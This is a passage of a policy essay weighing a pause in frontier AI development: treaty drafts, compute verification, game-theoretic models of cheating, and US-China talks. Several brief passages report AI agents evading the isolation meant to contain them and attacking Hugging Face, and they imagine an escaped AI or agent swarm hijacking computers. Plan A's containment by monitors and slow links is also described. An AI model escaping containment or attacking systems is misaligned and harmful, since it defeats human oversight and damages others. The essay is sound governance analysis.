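Forcing every developer to stop could itself do harm. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, founder of the brain-implant company Science Corporation, objected that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. That would be true of a rule against small training runs on ordinary computers. A rule that covers only the largest data centres would take less surveillance than that, but it would need more as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

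### Spending the pause too early

Politicians may get only one chance at a pause. If they halted development and nothing dramatic happened, voters might conclude that the danger had been invented. In 2023 Patel asked Yudkowsky whether campaigners should save the public's patience for something like GPT-6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and Patel still thinks it is too early to pause. It is easy to keep postponing the date, although his test was never really about a version number.

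Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also thinks it is too early for a pause. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), he put the chance of a very large, software-driven acceleration in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and wants companies to slow down substantially.

In Gan's scenario, pausing too early is a much smaller mistake than pausing too late. In the case where the best time to start is month 9.2, starting immediately reduces risk by only three points less, while starting in the last weeks before the most capable systems arrive can make things worse. But the scenario begins only once AI has fully automated software engineering. If the United States paused alone before then, it might use up its year of lead before the most dangerous period. This is the best argument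 for waiting, but it applies only if rivals keep going. If they stopped too, an early pause would not reduce the lead, and Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

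## Draft international agreements and how compliance would be checked

If all the leading countries stopped together, none would have to give up its lead. But they would first have to agree on exactly what to stop, and each would want proof that the others had stopped. Two groups have worked out such a deal in detail. In late 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which the United States and China slow down together and reach superintelligence in 2040.

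### A treaty to halt development

The draft by Scher and colleagues would make it illegal to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP of compute. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, its data and its expected compute in advance, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission. A technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

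MIRI's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much, and training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much. Even PauseAI's proposed limit is ten times higher. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceed MIRI's limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. This rule would stop developers from improving existing models as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

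Scher and colleagues put the limit below the level of the best models because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because training methods will probably improve before any treaty takes effect. They describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

The draft also limits private ownership of chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

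An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips run below full speed in real training runs, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and get 7.3 days and two years.

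The table applies the slower rate to larger clusters. For each cluster size, it also gives the power the chips alone would use, at 700 watts each, and the date by which Scher and colleagues would want authorities to have registered every such cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
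| 100 | 70 kW | 3 days | 9.5 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |

These targets conflict with the treaty text, which gives countries only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Someone with 16 chips at home could still pass 10^22 FLOP within weeks, so the rule on medium-sized runs would depend partly on people's honesty. But breaking the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP with the same chips would take years, which might give investigators time to find out. With a thousand hidden chips it would take a month, so the ban depends on the authorities' ability to find clusters much smaller than a commercial data centre.

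Better training methods would weaken this protection every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. To maintain the protection, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. At the tenfold rate that Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks most likely, the limit would fall below one chip in little more than a year. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it is possible.

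The draft therefore also restricts research. It would ban work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, that spreads training across many small sites, or that improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Developers of medium-sized models could use only techniques on an approved list. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out.

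An executive council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and each would have a veto. Countries that broke the rules, or that stayed outside and tried to build superintelligence, would first face sanctions. If those failed, members could sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict.

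### A deal to slow down and start again

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It runs year by year from the present to 2040 because Kokotajlo and his colleagues think most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write down how they would succeed.

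*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Each country declares its chips, and all new training stops for a while. After long negotiations, companies start training again under joint supervision.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes what happens next in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each side can send auditors to them. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s, development pauses when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in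 2040.

Companies would have to publish how they train frontier models, including their architectures and alignment techniques, so that outside researchers could look for dangerous practices and hidden biases. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the benefit in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Data centres that serve customers would stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

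Each country would also hold kill switches for chips that the other had installed since the deal. If the deal collapsed, either could destroy the other's new computing power but would lose its own. The proposal's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

### Why the plans differ

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Nothing above 10^24 FLOP, with a few exceptions | A temporary halt, then stronger models under a rising ceiling |
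| Strongest AI in use during the wait | Models that exist when the treaty starts | Models as good as the best human experts |
| Research on general-purpose AI | Mostly banned | Published |
| Chips the authorities must find | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | About 98.5% of all chips |
| End of the wait | When alignment is reliable, perhaps after decades | 2040 in the scenario |

Much of the disagreement is about whether people could safely use AI as good as the best human experts. Plan A would keep these models in guarded data centres, with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades. Other AIs and human monitors would watch everything the models did. Alexander accepts that these safeguards would fail against a superintelligence but thinks they could work for AI one level below that.

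Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before AI can automate AI research, because they doubt that people could safely rely on such models to solve alignment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the isolation meant to contain them, which supports this caution, although security at the company's test site was much weaker than what Plan A describes. No one knows how well Plan A's security would hold against much more capable models.

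The plans also treat hidden chips differently. The Plan A scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. In one version of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 of them. At the rate used above, that project would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 83 minutes.

Plan A can tolerate a small secret project because the monitored companies would have roughly 200 times as much computing power for research and would keep advancing. Alexander reports that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If everyone else stopped, as the MIRI draft requires, the secret project could eventually become the most advanced in the world. A full halt therefore requires much more thorough searches than a managed slowdown.

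But open research would help a secret project, whose staff could read about each new method once a company published it. Plan A tries to limit this by having companies improve their models mainly with more computing power instead of better methods. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains. The figure of a decade is therefore a rough estimate, and much of Plan A's timetable depends on it.

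### Finding the chips

Both plans begin with chips because inspectors can measure computing power, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier study divides verification into tracking chips, checking that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying the results of model evaluations.

To find the chips, authorities would start with sales records from chip designers, factories and server makers. Satellites can also detect large data centres by their substations, power lines and heat. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* already estimates the power and computing capacity of the largest sites from satellite images and building permits, without official access.

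Smaller sites are harder to count. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power. One such site could hold tens of thousands of H100s. An image also doesn't show who rents the chips inside.

Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to any place that uses an unusual amount of electricity, including aluminium smelters, in case someone had converted it into a data centre. Sales records also have gaps because of smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

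At each declared site, inspectors would compare the chips with a register of serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely does this kind of work at nuclear facilities, where it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. If a country suspected that another had an undeclared site, it could ask for a surprise inspection. Under the MIRI draft, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

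A serious flaw in this part of the draft is that the executive council must approve every surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still use its intelligence services to monitor the other, but they might not be able to prove a suspected violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows similar inspections of any site, and its members cannot refuse them. However, Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no country has ever requested one.

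### Telling training from use

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the chips are running finished models or training new ones. The amount of data the chips exchange is a useful clue, because with present methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could also require slow cables between groups of chips, which would still allow a company to run a chatbot but not to train a large model.

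A MIRI design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a more thorough check:

1. Devices called network taps record the data that passes between servers.
2. The operator commits to this record, so that nobody can change it later without leaving a trace.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the record at random.
4. A separate computer with no outside connection repeats those computations with the approved model.

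If the company was running that model, the results will match. Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If 1% of the entries were false, 500 random checks would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one. Reproducing a chatbot's answers takes only about two megabytes of input for a million tokens (words or parts of words). A large training run should exceed the allowance of data or computing power by a factor of at least a million.

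The check protects trade secrets because inspectors never have to take the data away. But it covers only chips the inspectors know about, and both sides would have to trust the equipment.

This technology is not ready, and Alexander expects it to take one to two years. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring features inside the chips would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres, or the owners would have to switch the chips off. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that people have begun work on equipment that would restrict existing chips to running finished models. Governments that want to be able to pause in 2028 would need to pay for that work now.

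### Checking on researchers

A ban on research is much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, from search warrants to lie detectors. To show the difficulty, he cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let anyone own twice that many without inspection.

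However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a large cluster to test its results. Most large clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors could use software to scan the code for every permitted training run and flag unfamiliar methods. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks because it would stop people from using legal data centres to finish illegal research.

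The other checks depend on people. Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers have skills relevant to frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. Full-time auditors could also work inside AI companies, as American regulators have at nuclear power plants since 1978.

Scher puts the most trust in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. This would work better in some countries than in others, since exposing a secret military programme is much riskier than exposing accounting fraud.

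Criminal penalties would deter many people from attempting frontier research. Scher guesses that they would cut it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative. He also warns that AI systems may soon do most AI research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, so there would be fewer people to interview or to inform on it. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy verification would be.

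The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic about AI agreements in general. It finds workable ways to verify many of them, though it expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons. The evidence supports more confidence in verifying agreements on large training runs than agreements on research, because large runs need equipment that inspectors can find and examine, while prohibited research may involve only a few people and a small cluster.

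### Whether enforcement would become oppressive or permanent

AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause might never end. He put the chance of legal restrictions holding back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end, at between 10% and 50%. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, introduced after the Fukushima accident, was meant to last three months but led to a complete phase-out. An AI pause might go the same way because nobody can strictly prove that a new system is safe. The compute overhang would also grow, so lifting the pause would look more dangerous the longer it lasted.

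He thought that keeping such a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, because advanced AI would keep getting cheaper to build. Any country that broke the rules could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, where the rewards are much smaller. He cited Nick Bostrom's imagined "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around the neck. He also feared that the distrust such a system created would outlast the pause. He would accept even this if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he saw no strong evidence that one was.

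That evidence is stronger now, but his point about enforcement still holds. Governments would have to police either research or, before long, ordinary computers. They could enforce a halt of a few years by focusing on data centres and a limited group of specialists, but if it lasted several decades, they might have to intrude much further into private life.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement they propose. They reply that the United States already inspects nuclear sites, controls exports and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow powers, openness and control by several countries would reduce the danger. They also think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, since it could leave a few people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, the halt would create new powers long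 before anyone needed them.

One measure in Scher's catalogue is software that would scan what people type into AI models, and what the models answer, for signs of forbidden research. This would affect almost everyone who uses AI. AI companies already scan conversations for some dangerous uses, but an international authority would need to know that the scanning covered nearly every chip. A government could use the same system to look for political dissent, and Scher warns that several of his methods could serve political repression if countries adopted them without safeguards.

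Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should allow for a long halt, which leaders could later shorten, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A conference would review the agreement every three years. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and found ways to prevent misuse.

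Under the treaty's voting rules, permanently relaxing its limits would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the halt after the other had decided it was safe to resume development. Scher and colleagues chose this rule to protect the limits from short-term political pressure. It does that, but it also makes continuing the halt the default, which is what Matthew Barnett feared.

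Plan A agrees with him that a very long delay would be hard to maintain. Alexander writes that completely stopping progress in chips and methods might need "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and he also expects treaties to break down eventually. This is why the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. But Alexander says that if the AIs of 2040 needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

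The plan is also vague about who would decide to end the pause. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan describes in detail how the two countries would watch and deter each other but has no real procedures for making decisions. Once people were very sure that the AIs were aligned, the two governments would give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected leaders would still set everyday policy. If people later regretted giving AIs this authority, that decision might be much harder to reverse than a ban on training.

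## Whether rivals would join and keep an agreement

Either draft would need the consent of the United States and China, and many people doubt that they would give it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence on these grounds. He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. An American halt, he wrote, would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote him as an example of a common argument, which has three premises:

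1. A country that stops alone will fall behind.
2. Falling behind is worse than the risks of racing.
3. No country can trust its rivals to stop.

A government that accepts all three will keep racing, even if it thinks everyone would be better off stopping together. A country that stops alone will eventually fall behind, though a country in the lead can pause for as long as its lead lasts. The rest of the argument depends on what governments fear most and what they can verify.

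### When stopping is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it, which would be a catastrophe for both. A country that pauses resumes development later with every precaution. The researchers assume its superintelligence would be perfectly safe, which is optimistic.

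Suppose a safe win is worth 100 points and a safe defeat is worth nothing. For two equally capable countries, the model's formula gives these average scores, depending on how bad a catastrophe is:

| What happens | Catastrophe counts as −100 | Catastrophe counts as −400 | Catastrophe counts as −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| You race, the other pauses | 57 | 20 | −53 |
| Both race | 28 | −18 | −108 |
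| You pause, the other races | 6 | −31 | −104 |

At −100, racing is better whatever the other country does, so both race and get 28 points each instead of the 50 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At −400, each country does best by copying the other, as in Grace's game. This is an assurance game. At −1,000, pausing is better even if the other country races.

The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe is scored at about −159 or worse. If the loser would still get 30 points, for example from medicines that the winner's superintelligence invented, the threshold is about −81. The claim that racing always serves a country's interest therefore holds only if its government thinks a catastrophe is not much worse than defeat.

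In an assurance game, governments can cooperate without being certain that their rivals will. With the scores in the −400 column, a country should pause if it thinks there is more than a 31% chance that its rival will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which each country gets 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. In that example, an 11% chance is enough. Inspections could therefore miss a good deal of cheating and still make cooperation worthwhile.

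Katzke and Futerman also argue that the usual argument for racing is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring overwhelming military power. If they are right, a rival might attack American data centres before the project was finished, and losing control of the system would be a disaster for the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge could use it against their own government. This is a good reply to people who expect the winner to dominate the world, but it has less force against those who expect a smaller advantage.

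A government can also fear catastrophe and still race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would reverse that decision.

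Agreement is harder if one country is well ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries paused or both raced, and a catastrophe counts as −200. The leader should then pause whether or not its rival does, but the follower should race, because it has a better chance of winning by racing while the leader pauses.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, American opinion polls and the policies that followed the 2023 pause letter, such as President Biden's order on safety tests, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The evidence shows that public concern has grown, but we can learn little from it about how Trump or Xi Jinping would weigh a catastrophe against defeat.

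### How long a country has to respond to cheating

If governments do face a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, and an agreement must make cheating worse for each government than complying. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan calculates how long an agreement could do this.

He assumes a follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, whether from published papers, stolen secrets or the leader's products. Because the follower slows down once the leader halts, catching up takes longer than six months. In the simplest version, the catch-up time in months is

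*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *u*),

where *d* is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month. The symbol *u* is how many times faster this learning is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *d* is 13% and *u* is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months, twice the original lead. In Gan's fuller model, where AI speeds up research, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader.

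Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated the share that would make them consistent. The resulting 81% is therefore not independent evidence for the 12 months. In the simple version, a four-month lag would imply 94%, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a country that secretly resumed development after two years would have 16 times as much as when the pause began. It would catch up much sooner, leaving its rival less time to discover the cheating and restart.

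Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other races. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts, so both race and get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

As the window shrinks, inspectors need to work harder to keep the chance at 32%. But each country gains only 1.5 by complying instead of racing, so neither would accept monitoring that uses up more than that gain.

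| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, although the gap between their models has not changed. Other assumptions give different dates:

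| Assumption | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the agreement safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. Gan models a pause of 36 months. After month 31.8, a side that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before development resumed, so the figure does not mark the point at which the agreement collapses.

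Plan A includes a pause of about five years. In Gan's main example, the countries would stop wanting to pay for monitoring more than three years before the pause ended. Halving the cost of monitoring would help, but probably not enough, because the window would keep shrinking. The governments would need monitoring to become much cheaper during the pause, or they would need to limit computing power. In the model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a treaty that also froze the stock of AI chips would keep it from shrinking. That freeze would cost both countries far more than a halt to training.

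### How far to trust the dates

These results describe one imagined scenario, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. He chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself, and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control.

The payoffs assume that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If Gan instead uses the figures from his own simulation, where the risk is 80%, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would keep waiting even if its rival cheated, so its threat to restart is not credible. In a milder version, where the risk is 28%, the agreement fails almost immediately because it offers too little benefit.

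Gan's standard for deterrence is also low. At a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheated would still escape detection about two times in three. At his assumed prices, raising the chance to 50% would cost 1.56 at the start, already more than the agreement is worth to either country. Leaders who wanted to be fairly sure of catching a cheat would need much cheaper inspections than Gan assumes.

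But cheating may also be less tempting than he supposes. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full three years, the follower would overtake the leader's halted models. But the leader would develop much faster after restarting, and would still be first to build an AI better than top human experts in every field. So the payoffs make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for an attack.

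Gan does not mention that inspections can reveal military secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think this would be less of a problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary uses of AI and armies would not yet depend on it. Their argument is less plausible than when they made it in 2024, because companies now train their most advanced models in the same kind of data centres that serve businesses and governments.

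The shrinking window is better supported than any of the dates, because it requires only that chips keep accumulating during the pause and that a country could use them to cheat. Gan also tried a slower scenario in which AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts, and the main date moved only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

### Rules at home while a rival races

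Without an agreement, a government might still slow its own companies, but Gan finds that some ways of doing so can increase the danger to the world. His results depend heavily on whether the first country to reach the end of the scenario can then stop its rival's dangerous development, or whether the rival continues and causes a catastrophe of its own.

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the other continues |
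|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Waiting period before new models may help with research | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on the risk in any one month | 97% | 99% |

Without the follower, the risk ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the waiting period would lower it to 68%. Both rules slow the leader most when its models are already very capable. This gives the follower time to build equally dangerous models, so the world faces two sources of danger for longer. Fixed limits on research spread the delay over the whole period and avoid much of this problem.

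The results apply to rules of a particular strictness, so they don't show that every waiting period or risk ceiling would backfire. If the other country's development remains dangerous after the first country finishes, every policy in the table leaves the risk above 85%, so no domestic rule is a good substitute for an agreement.

### Chips and the American lead

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. In March 2025, it had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and both countries have added a great deal of computing power since.

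Even so, China looks stronger than the follower in Gan's main example, whose own research achieves only what the leader could with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. When Gan raises that figure to about 18%, close to the ratio in Epoch AI's data, the follower catches up in 7.6 months and cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. With equal computing power, the follower catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement never starts at the assumed monitoring cost. The comparison is rough because a country's total computing power differs from what its best developer can use. But it suggests that 18.9 months is too optimistic for a deal with China, and that a deal would become harder to keep as Chinese chip production improved.

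American export controls therefore lengthen the response window, but China's government sees them as an attempt to hold the country back. It has also been reluctant to depend on American chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing deliberately delayed earlier purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips while officials debated this dependence. The United States tightened its controls again just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

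Better security might give the leader more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Plan A would give up much of this advantage by having companies publish their methods.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI risk in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments had no further direct engagement on AI safety for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes US Treasury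 Secretary Scott Bessent on its narrow purpose, which was to agree on a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

The presidents met again in Washington in September, shortly after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for the two countries to slow AI development together. Both governments had already rejected the idea. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

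The Washington meeting produced two written commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments. China's State Council confirmed a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November. The White House version is almost identical but replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all artificial intelligence. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not specifically about AI that surpasses humans.

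In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. According to BigGo Finance, they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

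Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither government put it in a written statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither has explained how it would work.

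None of these agreements limits training or provides for chip counts or inspections. The incident channel could still help if an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, because officials could quickly explain that it was an accident. In a future pause, they could also use it to ask about a suspicious data centre, but a country that was cheating could lie.

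### Whether China would want a deal

Chinese critics of a slowdown mostly object to America's motives. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites experts interviewed by China's Global Times, who said that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who want to race both aim to contain China. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes the chip debate in Washington as an effort to keep China from catching up. It notes that in May 2026 Anthropic called for measures to slow China's AI development. Four months later the company's head was asking for a slower pace, so Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious.

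This suspicion does not mean that China is determined to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. Alibaba's plans count against that view, but they are one company's plans, not a declared national goal. Xi has also spoken more favourably about safety cooperation than Trump has. He risks little by doing so, though, and China's government has not said what limits it would accept on its own companies.

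American and European analysts had low expectations before the September meeting. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, was a little more hopeful in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which did not rule out a slowdown.

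In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Anton Leicht pointed out that companies have no agreed standard for what counts as a slower pace, that Trump does not want a slowdown, and that Congress is unlikely to act in time. Scott Singer called the science of verification "nascent" and said it was not yet clear what is technically possible.

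Singer thinks Beijing's rejection reflects its rivalry with the United States and may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible, since a government is more likely to believe a warning from its own engineers than one from a competitor. But the change could come late, after Chinese developers had closed much of the gap, which would leave both countries less time to respond to cheating.

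## Slowdowns by the companies themselves

Governments may take years to agree on a halt, if they ever do, so any slowdown in the near future will probably have to start with the companies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him within hours. They agreed to something milder than a pause, but a company that slows down alone may still lose its place to a competitor.

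### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building stronger models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the Internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

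His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

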